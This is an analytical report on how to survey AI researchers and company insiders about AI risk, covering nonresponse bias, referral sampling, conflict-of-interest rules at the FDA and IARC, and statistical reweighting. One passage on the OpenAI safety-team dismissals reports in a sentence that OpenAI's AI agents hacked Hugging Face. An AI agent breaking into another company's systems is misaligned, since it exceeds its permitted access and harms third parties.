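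The most direct way to learn what non-respondents think is to keep asking them until they answer. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had ignored their survey, and three replied. Those three may differ from the 25 who still didn't reply, and three answers are too few to reveal even a large difference between respondents and non-respondents. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. That would be a better test, because the larger payment could be offered to randomly chosen people on the list.

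Even if the 5% describes the field's opinion accurately, researchers who have thought more about the risk might know better. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about extinction risk gave a median of 9%. One table in the paper shows a much larger gap, with 71% of this group giving extremely bad outcomes a probability over 10%, compared with 34% of the others. That table is probably mistaken, because the next one gives a median of 5% for both groups on the same question. The 2025 survey of 111 experts similarly found that the least concerned people were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Grace and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their data whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people go looking for the arguments.

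### Industry, academia and the people on neither list

In the 2023 survey, the median probability given to extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% among both industry and academic researchers. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about human-level AI, giving an extremely good outcome a median probability of 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups.

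The UCL survey found modest differences in attitude between industry and academic researchers. Industry researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. The UCL team did not publish a comparison for existential risk. Similar shares of industry researchers (43%) and academics (47%) thought AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's work.

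The closest measure of an affiliation gap in AI surveys shows roughly no difference between industry researchers and other respondents on extinction risk. In studies of GM crops and chemicals, by contrast, company scientists saw less danger. But "industry" here includes anyone at a company who publishes AI research, even at firms that have never trained a large model, so not all of them are insiders in the sense used for Anthropic's staff. Industry researchers' share of respondents was also only 61% of their share of non-respondents. If the industry researchers who didn't respond think like those who did, reweighting would not change the median. However, a study based on 25 interviews found that academics were more sceptical about explosive progress than staff at frontier AI companies, so the broad industry category may hide a difference.

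Author lists can also miss people who work at frontier AI companies, however high the response rate. AI Impacts' 2023 list included only people who had published at one of the six venues in 2022. Much of the work at a frontier AI company never leads to a paper, because the company keeps it secret or because the job is to run computers, test models or manage people. Someone who published regularly at a university could drop off the list within a year or two of joining such a company. The UCL team chose arXiv partly because researchers at companies use it, and accepted papers from as far back as 2020. Even so, 77% of its respondents worked at universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues expect company researchers to become harder to hear from as more of the field moves into firms with reasons for secrecy.

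Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 100 publish. Those 100 put the risk of catastrophe at 5% on average, and the other 900 put it at 15%. The average for the whole company is 14%, but a survey of authors would find 5% even if every author replied honestly. If the two estimates were reversed, the survey would overstate the staff's concern. Nobody knows whether surveying only authors understates or overstates concern, because nobody has published a comparison of staff who publish with colleagues who don't.

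Organisers can recruit by job instead of by publication, but then they usually have no complete list to work from. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts who qualified through relevant experience, which could be at an AI company, or research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people from a database and from participants' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The other 109 or so volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. This group has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it. The wider entry rules let in experts whom an author list would miss, but they also made it easy for people with strong views on AI risk to join.

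## Interviews with AI company staff recruited by referral

AI companies don't give outsiders a list of their staff, so researchers who want to interview employees who never publish must find them another way. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found participants for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* through papers, conferences and personal recommendations. They asked leading researchers whether AI would take over AI research, and whether this might cause an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Two earlier interview studies of the same subject had eight and five participants.

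| Route | Where the names came from | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | Papers found by searching for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" | 7 |
| Workshops | Workshops at two AI conferences in 2024, including one on models that improve themselves | 8 |
| Networks and referrals | Participants' recommendations and the interviewers' professional contacts | 10 |

Some of those contacts came from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also paid for the study. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, from professors to PhD students. The other five worked at large technology companies, a start-up and nonprofits.

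All three routes favoured people who were already interested in AI that does AI research. The literature search covered critics of the idea, but it would have missed anyone who thought it too silly to write about.

### What the participants said

Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other dangers worse, for example by leading sooner to AI that could help someone build a weapon. Seventeen feared that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. Sixteen also gave technical reasons to doubt that progress would become explosive, which is consistent with calling the risk severe, since a severe risk can be unlikely.

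The order of the questions may have raised the count. Before asking about risk, the interviewers asked how AI might speed up AI research, whether the participant had read a well-known scenario in which this happens in 2027, and whether an intelligence explosion was likely. They then asked how worrying the automation of AI research was compared with other AI risks. In the AI Impacts survey, naming loss of control as the cause of a catastrophe doubled the median estimate.

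The count also depends on how someone sorts long, hedged answers into categories. Field devised the categories alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the transcripts for the paper's charts, including the one on how seriously people took the risk. Nobody measured whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. On another question, according to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their most advanced models to themselves. In the results section, only ten of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, while four expected public release and six were in between.

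Academics and staff at frontier AI companies differed most over how clear the path to automated research was. Most company researchers expected steady improvements to be enough, while academics more often thought that AI would need a conceptual breakthrough. Every interviewee from a frontier company reported regular discussions of the subject at work, and one praised the company's leaders for raising it themselves. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers ever thought about it.

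Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, lists three explanations that participants gave for the divide: believers are more likely to join the companies, staff have watched from the inside as progress beat expectations, and companies that answer to investors have reason to exaggerate. The interviews show that people in the field recognise all three, but not how much each contributes. The four former company researchers had mixed views on how clear the path was, but four people are too few to show whether leaving changes someone's mind or doubters are more likely to leave.

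The academics were under pressure too. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. A student said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought an academic could lose funding for it. Some of the affiliation gap may therefore come from academics who keep quiet about their worries.

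### How far 157 missing people could move the result

The views of the other 157 invitees are unknown, so the safest summary is a pair of worst-case bounds. If none of them considered automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, the share of all 182 invitees who did would be 20 / 182, or 11%. If all of them did, it would be (20 + 157) / 182, or 97%.

In general, if r is the proportion of invitees who take part and s is the proportion of participants who hold the view,

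lowest possible share = r × s

highest possible share = r × s + (1 − r)

The two differ by 1 − r, the proportion who did not take part, which is 86 percentage points here. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 25 is narrower, from about 59% to 93%, but only because it treats the 25 as a random sample.

Narrower bounds require an assumption about the missing people. If at least 40% of them shared the view, and they were no more likely to share it than the participants were, the range shrinks to between 45% and 80%. But nothing in the study supports 40% over 20% or 60%, so the lower bound depends on a guess. Knowing whether company staff refused more often than academics would help, but Field and colleagues did not break down the refusals by employer or recruitment route.

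Even the range from 11% to 97% applies only to the people invited. A search for papers on the limits of language models, for example, would have produced a different list of people, and the range for that list might be very different.

### What a small set of interviews can establish

Interviews can show that some people hold a view and why they hold it. At most 11 of the 20 worried participants were current or former staff of frontier AI companies, so at least nine had never worked at one. This refutes the claim that only people at those companies take the danger seriously, even if the sample is unrepresentative.

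Interviews can find what a survey average hides, as a study of a different question shows. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked why AI safety and ethics researchers so rarely run studies with human participants. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. In the survey, career damage seemed a minor obstacle, with an average rating of about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 4. But one interviewee avoided such studies because she feared that colleagues in a theoretical field would dismiss them as "'woman' research". The low average may well be right for the group, but readers could not have learned of her concern from it.

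Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and they acknowledge that people who agreed to an interview probably already had an interest in human studies. One interviewee argued that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if the questions and the work are good. Researchers can learn a lot about reasons and mechanisms from ten people, but not what share of a profession agrees with them.

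The limits of a small sample are easily lost in a summary. In their paper, Field and colleagues said they were making no definitive claims about a consensus, and they counted two participants who clearly dismissed the idea of recursive AI improvement. But Field later wrote, in a summary recommending policies to the US government, that the participants "do not disagree about whether recursive AI improvement is possible".

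### Why referral distorts a sample

Referral favours well-connected people because each acquaintance might recommend them. If participants pick names at random from the people they know, someone with 20 contacts is four times as likely to be recommended as someone with five.

Recruiting by referral also favours people who think like the first participants. Suppose half of a field is worried about AI, and each person recommends someone with the same view 80% of the time. If the first participant is worried, the next person in the chain has an 80% chance of being worried too. The chance falls to 68% at the second step and 61% at the third, and it takes about five steps to come within four points of the true 50%. A researcher who stops after one or two steps will mostly hear the opinions of the people who started the chain.

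Field and colleagues tried to counter this by asking participants to suggest people who might have thought deeply about the subject, take a different angle or disagree with them. This probably widened the range of arguments they heard, but it doesn't make the share of participants holding each view a more accurate estimate of the share in the field. Suppose 90 of the 100 people in a field are worried and ten are not. If five worried participants each recommend one person who disagrees with them, and all ten are interviewed, half the sample are sceptics, five times their share of the field.

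Respondent-driven sampling is an attempt to get usable shares out of referrals. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn developed it in the 1990s for groups with no membership list, such as people who inject drugs. Participants each recruit a few others from the group and report how many of its members they know. The analyst then gives each person a weight of one divided by that number, to offset the extra chances that well-connected people had of entering the sample. If person i gives the answer yᵢ and has dᵢ contacts, the estimate is

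weighted mean = Σ(yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ(1 / dᵢ)

Suppose four AI researchers estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Two have 20 contacts each and say 20%, and two have five contacts each and say 5%. The raw mean is 12.5%. The weighted mean weights each answer by one divided by the researcher's number of contacts. Its numerator is 20/20 + 20/20 + 5/5 + 5/5 = 4 and its denominator is 1/20 + 1/20 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.5, which gives 4 / 0.5 = 8%. The weighted mean is lower because the researchers with five contacts were only a quarter as likely to enter the sample, so each represents four times as many people in the field.

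The correction works only under conditions that interviews with a small elite rarely meet:

| Assumption | Interviews with AI company staff |
|---|---|
| People recruit at random from their contacts | Field and colleagues asked for people with particular knowledge or a different opinion |
| If one person knows another, the other knows them too | Junior researchers may recommend a famous scientist who has never heard of them |
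| People report accurately how many eligible contacts they have | The published interview questions do not ask for this number |
| Chains are long enough for the starting points to stop mattering | Ten people cannot form many long chains, and some of the ten were the interviewers' own contacts |
| Chains can reach everyone in the group | Staff at a secretive company may prefer not to name colleagues |
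| Accepting an invitation is unrelated to opinion | Most of the people invited did not take part, for unknown reasons |

In a small sample, one person with few contacts can also dominate the estimate. Suppose the example included a fifth researcher who has only one contact and says 50%. That researcher's weight would be 1, twice the combined weight of the other four, and the estimate would rise from 8% to 36%. In a sample of several hundred, one such person would hardly change the estimate.

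### What employees are free to say

An employee who agrees to be interviewed may still not be free to explain their answers. They can usually give a probability without revealing secrets, but describing the unreleased model that informed it might break a confidentiality agreement. The interviewer then cannot easily tell a well-founded estimate from a guess.

Some contracts have also restricted criticism by people who have left. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Such agreements could silence the former staff who resigned over a danger. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained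 in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

The law offers some protection, but little of it applies to interviews. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that AI staff fear involve nothing illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers warnings about AI safety, but only about catastrophic risks, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as those involving more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who notices the same danger while training a model may not be protected.

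A bill still pending in Congress in August 2026 would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law.

An employee's legal protection also depends on whom they tell. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) includes a summary of the law by Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI. He wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who tell private groups or the press. A university researcher conducting interviews is presumably also a private third party. If so, a participant who revealed confidential facts to explain an estimate would have little protection.

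### The dismissals at OpenAI

Bullock was commenting on OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. The dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its AI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

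OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

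The three researchers describe their dismissals differently. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work, and that she had asked IT to remove it once she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, and believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. In their joint letter of 8 October, the researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and they deny leaking to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's latest model.

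The public evidence is not enough to decide between these accounts, but other employees can become more careful without knowing which is right. The letter describes current staff as "afraid to speak", and if that is accurate, some people who would have accepted an interview a year earlier will now refuse or give milder answers. The effect on the average estimate is uncertain, because it will fall if fear mostly silences worried people but rise if only the most worried are willing to risk speaking.

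Field and colleagues finished their interviews a year before the dismissals. Their participants were anonymous, unlike the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. The interviewers replaced names with codes and let participants check their quotations before publication. But anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small field, because colleagues may recognise someone from a job title and a distinctive opinion. The paper's appendix also names a university alongside one student's quotations, although the stated method was to keep affiliations general.

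Field has since proposed that the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, run regular anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies. According to Bullock's reading of the law, employees might have more protection when talking to a government interviewer than to a private one, but only if the law covers the kind of information they disclose.

### When the company does the asking

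A company that surveys its own staff avoids several of these obstacles because it has a complete list of employees, and they can discuss unreleased models with it freely. But the employer reads the answers. Anthropic has surveyed its staff for at least three recent publications, two of them system cards, which report a company's tests of a new model.

| Survey | Staff who answered | Subject | Use of the results |
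|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher | A main input to the decision on whether the model had reached a safety threshold |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | The same | Part of the evidence on how far the model could work unaided |
| AI expectations, published October 2026 | 1,334 | What AI will be able to do by 2030, and its effects on work | Research on the economy |

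In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the staff survey between the results of automated tests and examples of work in which the model fell short of the company's own researchers, so readers can compare the staff's opinions with other evidence. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, so its assessment relied more on staff opinions.

The two surveys that fed into safety assessments were tiny compared with the one on the economy. Sixteen people may be enough to estimate a quantity, as research on expert panels suggests, but the safety question was partly a search for anyone who had seen the model do a junior researcher's whole job. Suppose 5% of the technical staff had seen this happen. A random sample of 16 would include at least one of them only 56% of the time, because

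1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

With 100 people the chance would be over 99%. A count of zero is also weak evidence about the rest of the staff, because even if none of 16 randomly chosen people thought the model could do the job, up to about 17% of their colleagues might think so.

A larger survey would help only if the company investigated even a single "yes", because averaging the answers would hide it. Although its follow-up on Opus 4.6 was one-sided, Anthropic did pursue every such answer.

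*The AI expectations gap*, by Anthropic's researchers Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), compares the staff's answers to the economic survey with those of American adults. *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, by CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), puts the number of adults surveyed at 10,980. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff also thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do in their jobs, a view that only 5% of American workers held about their own.

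The 52-percentage-point gap on Nobel-level discoveries is not an affiliation gap in the sense used here, because most American adults are not experts on AI. Selection, private knowledge and daily experience with the tools could all contribute to it, and experience probably does. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said a task well suited to it took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

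Despite these differences, Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So on jobs, the staff seem to differ from the public more in how fast they expect AI to improve than in what they think would follow. To find out whether the same is true of catastrophic risk, an organiser would have to ask staff and outside experts one question about how likely powerful AI is by a given date and another about how dangerous it would be if it arrived.

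## Corrections through panel rules and statistical adjustment

An organiser who suspects that a panel leans one way can change its membership before it meets or adjust its numbers afterwards. Health agencies have long relied on membership rules, and researchers have checked how those rules affect votes.

### Letting interested people speak but not decide

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes working groups of scientists to judge whether a substance can cause cancer. A scientist from a company that makes the substance can attend as an observer. Under the IARC guidelines of March 2026, observers declare their financial interests, and the agency publishes the relevant ones with the results. Observers may speak only when the chair invites them, usually after the group has discussed some of the data, and must stay silent while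 the group reaches its verdict. They may not draft text or sit with the experts at lunch.

IARC appoints people as invited specialists when the group needs their knowledge but they have a conflict of interest. Specialists join the scientific discussion but not the final evaluation. IARC (2019) also barred them from chairing meetings and from drafting text that describes or interprets cancer data. The SSHAC rules for earthquake panels let one person be an advocate and an evaluator at different times, whereas IARC gives these roles to different people.

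The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, objects that IARC treats experts who work outside universities and research institutes as observers, apparently assuming that they all have conflicts of interest. The arrangement may also exclude a company scientist's most useful knowledge. Observers are there to help the group consider all the published information, and IARC accepts only final government reports and studies that a journal has published or accepted. A tsunami calculation like TEPCO's, which stayed inside the company for three years, would not have qualified.

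The US National Academies, whose committees advise the government on science, exclude fewer people. Their *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) distinguishes bias from conflict of interest. Bias is a leaning that comes from a person's ideas or close association with a group. It rarely disqualifies anyone, and the Academies try to balance one leaning against another. A conflict is a current interest, usually financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. It disqualifies a person unless the Academies decide that it is unavoidable and disclose it. An employee of an aerospace company could therefore join a broad study of future space missions, but not a committee formed mainly to review that company's work, though the employee could still give that committee information.

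This policy counts only current interests, so an engineer who left a company last month and sold all their shares has no conflict under it, although they are still an insider by the definition used here. In 2021 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, complained that the Academies did not disclose enough about members' possible conflicts, called the institution's credibility "shaky" and made 11 recommendations (POGO, 2021). The January 2025 version of the National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form* covers relevant ties and public statements from the past five years, which the Academies then disclose. It excludes investments worth less than $15,000 but sets no minimum for pay.

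### Votes on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether a drug is safe and effective. Many members have worked for drug companies. The FDA publishes transcripts that record members' declared ties and their votes, so researchers can compare the two.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 FDA meetings from 2001 to 2004. They worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting expert declared a financial tie, but the FDA rarely told anyone to stay away. To analyze votes, the researchers used 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, took one question from each, and hid members' ties from the person recording the votes.

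Members with any tie were 1.10 times as likely as untied members to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). If 60% of untied members voted yes, for example, 66% of tied members would too. This ratio applies only to a member's own vote, although Lurie and colleagues describe it as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug.

They also recounted the votes without the members who had industry ties. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four. These figures can exaggerate bias because they include unanimous votes. When three members with ties leave a committee that voted 12 to 0, the margin falls from 12 to 9 even though everyone agreed. It is more telling that the recount did not reverse the outcome of any meeting.

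The study had only 11 meetings with which to test the most obvious conflict, a tie to the company whose drug was under review, and that was too few. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) had much more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings over 15 years. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, later extended the data to 21 years. The results of the extended analysis are summarised in the American Economic Association's conference programme *Expertise, Regulatory Incentives, and Oversight in Health Care* (2026). The table compares tied members with untied ones in all three analyses.

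| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues: relative risk of a yes vote | Pham-Kanter: odds ratio for a vote in the maker's favour | Kanter, 2026: difference in votes for the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 1.49 (p = 0.03), if to the maker alone | 15 percentage points more |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) | No detectable difference | No difference |
| To both | Not separated | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | Not given |

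If untied members voted for the maker 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.49 would raise the figure to 69% for members tied only to the maker. For those who sat on an advisory board only for the maker, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would raise it to 88%. Ties to several rival firms made no clear difference, perhaps because someone paid by all of them has less reason to please any one. According to the press release for the study, Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), members who took speaking or other honoraria from both the maker and its competitors were less likely than untied members to favour the maker.

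A company may invite people to its advisory board because they already like its drugs, so the 2014 result could be a selection effect. Kanter's later analysis partly addresses this by comparing the same person's votes during and outside their relationship with the company, depending on when the FDA happened to schedule each review. A lifelong fondness for new drugs would affect both votes. The 15-point gap is therefore more likely to be an incentive effect, although a company might also start paying someone just as they begin to like its products.

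The bias was concentrated in votes on matters other than approval, such as the safety of drugs already on sale. Lurie and colleagues describe a 2005 meeting that fits this pattern, though they did not include it in their data. The committee considered the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

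Excluding members with ties can change an outcome, but it seldom does when few members have them. At the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's data, about 13% of the people had a tie, or fewer than two on a committee of 13, so removing them could reverse only a close vote. Exclusion would change a panel made up largely of company staff far more.

The finding about competitors may not carry over to other industries. A consultant to a rival drug company gains nothing when the FDA approves the drug under review. But if a panel judges whether AI in general is dangerous, staff at every AI company share an interest in the answer, so working for a competitor doesn't make an expert more independent. Rivals might be better placed to judge one company's model, though they could have a reason to be harsh.

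### What exclusion costs

People often have industry ties because they know the subject, so excluding them can deprive a panel of expertise. A committee considering whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart met without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. The committee backed the drug. Outside cardiologists then reanalysed the trial data and linked muraglitazar to heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The drug never reached the market.

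Other evidence suggests this was not an isolated loss. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, used members' publications, grants and votes to estimate skill and bias. Members with industry ties were more skilled and also more inclined to vote for a drug, and removing the ties would have changed votes only slightly. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) examined what happened after Congress effectively shut out members with conflicts. Average expertise fell sharply, and votes for approval rose, though they would be expected to fall if industry money had been driving approvals. But the drugs under review also changed, so the new law may not explain the whole rise.

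James Cooper and Joseph Golec found in a 2015 report, summarised by the blog Policy and Medicine, that committees with conflicted members surprised the stock market less often. They took this as a sign of expertise, but the evidence for that is weak because investors were predicting what a committee would decide and may have allowed for its members' known ties.

Whether to trade knowledge for independence depends partly on the size of the panel. Suppose the true risk is 10%. Insiders' answers centre on 7% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and outsiders' centre on 10% with a standard deviation of 6. If people's errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of n people is

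bias² + variance / n

Suppose insiders share a bias of 3 and their individual errors have a variance of 4, while outsiders have no shared bias but a variance of 36. If individual errors are independent, the expected squared error of a panel's average estimate is the squared bias plus the variance divided by the number of members. For a panel of one, the insider is the better choice, with an expected squared error of 9 + 4 = 13 compared with 36 for an outsider. Averaging reduces the scatter but not the shared bias, so outsiders do better on panels of four or more. With ten members, the expected squared error is 9.4 for insiders and 3.6 for outsiders. Outsiders can lose this advantage if they share a bias of their own, such as one from their training.

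An organiser can also let experts with conflicts advise a panel without voting. The cardiologist with a conflict could have explained the heart data and left the decision to others. But testimony can be slanted too. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that financial ties affect members' votes. However, members of the public who spoke at the meetings were consistently more likely to testify in favour of a product if they had financial ties, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a company had flown a speaker to the meeting.

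Separating testimony from judgement therefore works only if the judges know who is paying the witness and can question what they hear. In the United States, they do not always know who is paying. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the FDA does not publish how it decides whether guest speakers have conflicts of interest. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) notes that the agency has also given less attention to committee members who represent patients and consumers but belong to groups that drug companies fund.

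*Innovation Adoption by Committee*, an analysis of meeting transcripts, found that discussion among members made FDA committees' decisions significantly more accurate. This is a reason to let the judges cross-examine insiders at length, which a written submission or prepared presentation would not allow.

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would limit the appointment of industry employees as official members of its advisory committees, though they could still attend meetings. Fierce Pharma's *FDA moves to block biopharma employees from serving on advisory committees* reports an exception for cases where only an industry employee has the necessary expertise. The rule changes little about who decides, because industry representatives already had no vote. Kanter told the trade publication BioSpace that the harder problem was the voting scientists' own ties to industry (*Banning Industry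 From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*).

### Reweighting without a census

If the panel has already met, an analyst can change how much each group counts. Take a panel that is 80% insiders, whose mean estimate of a risk is 4%, and 20% outsiders, whose mean is 12%. The raw mean is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6%. Giving the two groups equal weight raises it to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8%. If w is the share of the weight that goes to insiders,

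adjusted mean = 4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w

Pollsters also reweight their answers when they have interviewed too few young people, because they know from a census what share of the population is young. No census counts the people qualified to judge a reactor or an AI model, and even a perfect count would not settle which weights to use. If 95% of qualified people worked in the industry, weighting by headcount would give 4.4%, but a regulator who thought that pay had distorted their judgement might prefer the outsiders' 12%. Equal shares are also a choice, though they sound neutral, and they treat employment as the only difference that matters. An analyst who instead weighted a panel on GM crops by discipline could get a different answer from the same people.

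The number of outsiders matters as well. If this panel has ten members, equal weighting gives each of the two outsiders a quarter of the total and each insider a sixteenth. Suppose the outsiders said 4% and 20%. The second one alone then contributes 5 of the 8 points in the adjusted mean. Statisticians measure this loss of stability with an effective sample size,

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is now each person's weight. For this panel it is 1 / (2 × 0.25² + 8 × 0.0625²) = 6.4, so the ten people give an average about as stable as six or seven equally weighted ones would.

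Weighting also cannot correct an individual answer. If insiders believe 8% but say 4%, and outsiders say 12%, the equally weighted mean is 8% when it should be 10%. Publishing the two group means separately is safer than publishing only an adjusted figure, because readers can then choose their own weight w.

### Estimating what the refusers think

Reweighting by employer assumes that the insiders who accepted think like those who declined. To check this, an organiser can draw a random sample of the people who declined and try much harder to get their answers. Suppose 50 of 200 invitees accept and give a mean estimate of 4%. The organiser picks 30 of the other 150 at random and offers them more money and a short phone call. All 30 answer, with a mean of 10%. Those 30 represent all 150, so the estimate for the whole list is (50 × 4 + 150 × 10) / 200 = 8.5%.

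This works well if nearly everyone in the second sample answers and the extra effort does not change what they say. If only ten of the 30 reply, the organiser again has to guess about the other 20. Müller and Bostrom reached three of the 28 people they pursued.

A cheaper method compares early replies with late ones, assuming that people who answer only after several reminders resemble those who never answer. If the mean estimate rises from 4% in the first wave of replies to 5% in the second and 6% in the third, the analyst assumes that it would be higher still among people who never reply. But late repliers may just be busy, while people who never reply may object to the survey or fear their employer.

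Selection models replace the pursuit with an assumption about the link between willingness and opinion. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s. It has one equation for whether a person accepts and another for the person's answer, and it allows unmeasured influences on the two to be correlated. In its simplest form,

mean among those who accept = true mean + ρσλ

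where σ is the spread of answers, ρ is the correlation between willingness and the answer, and λ is a known number that grows as the acceptance rate falls. The analyst also needs something that changes acceptance without changing opinions. A randomly assigned payment is ideal.

Suppose an organiser offers half of a long list $50 and the other half $500. At $50, 15% accept and their mean is 9%. At $500, 45% accept and their mean is 7%. If everyone who would accept $50 would also accept $500, the people whom the extra money brought in have a mean of

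(0.45 × 7 − 0.15 × 9) / 0.30 = 6%

The answers of the 55% who refused even $500 are still unknown. If they would answer like the people who accepted only at the higher payment, the mean for the whole list is 0.45 × 7 + 0.55 × 6, or about 6.5%. Heckman's model assumes instead that willingness and answers follow a joint bell curve. Then λ is 1.55 at the lower payment and 0.88 at the higher one, and solving the two equations gives a true mean of about 4.4%. Both estimates fit the same data, and no data on the people who accepted can show which is right. The bell curve is also a poor description of probabilities, which cannot fall below zero and often bunch near it.

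None of these methods can recover the views of a group that the organiser never invited. Respondents are commonly weighted by 1/p, where p is the chance that such a person ends up in the sample. For someone outside the sampling frame, p is zero and there is no answer to weight. A follow-up sample comes from the same invitation list, and selection models and worst-case bounds cover only people who had the chance to refuse. If a company's list of current staff omits people who resigned over a danger, the organiser has to find and invite them.

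### Getting candid answers

Even well-chosen experts may not say what they think. Guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, lists four motives for misreporting: wanting to influence a decision, expecting to be judged on the outcome, wanting to seem knowledgeable, and having taken a strong public stand. Anonymity should help with the last three, because nobody can link the answer to the person. It does little about the wish to influence a decision, since an anonymous answer still counts towards the result.

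Anonymity is hard to guarantee on a small panel, as it was in the interviews with AI company staff. It also prevents the organiser from checking an answer with the person who gave it, which Anthropic did with five of the sixteen staff. Meyer and Booker list the conflict between people who want named answers and those who want anonymity as a common difficulty in running a panel. One compromise is to publish the members' names but label their answers only with letters, while an outside body keeps the record of whose letter is whose and passes on questions.

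To test whether fear is affecting the answers, an organiser could randomly assign half of the staff to sign their forms and the other half to answer anonymously. But with eight people in each half and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the test would detect only a very large effect of signing.

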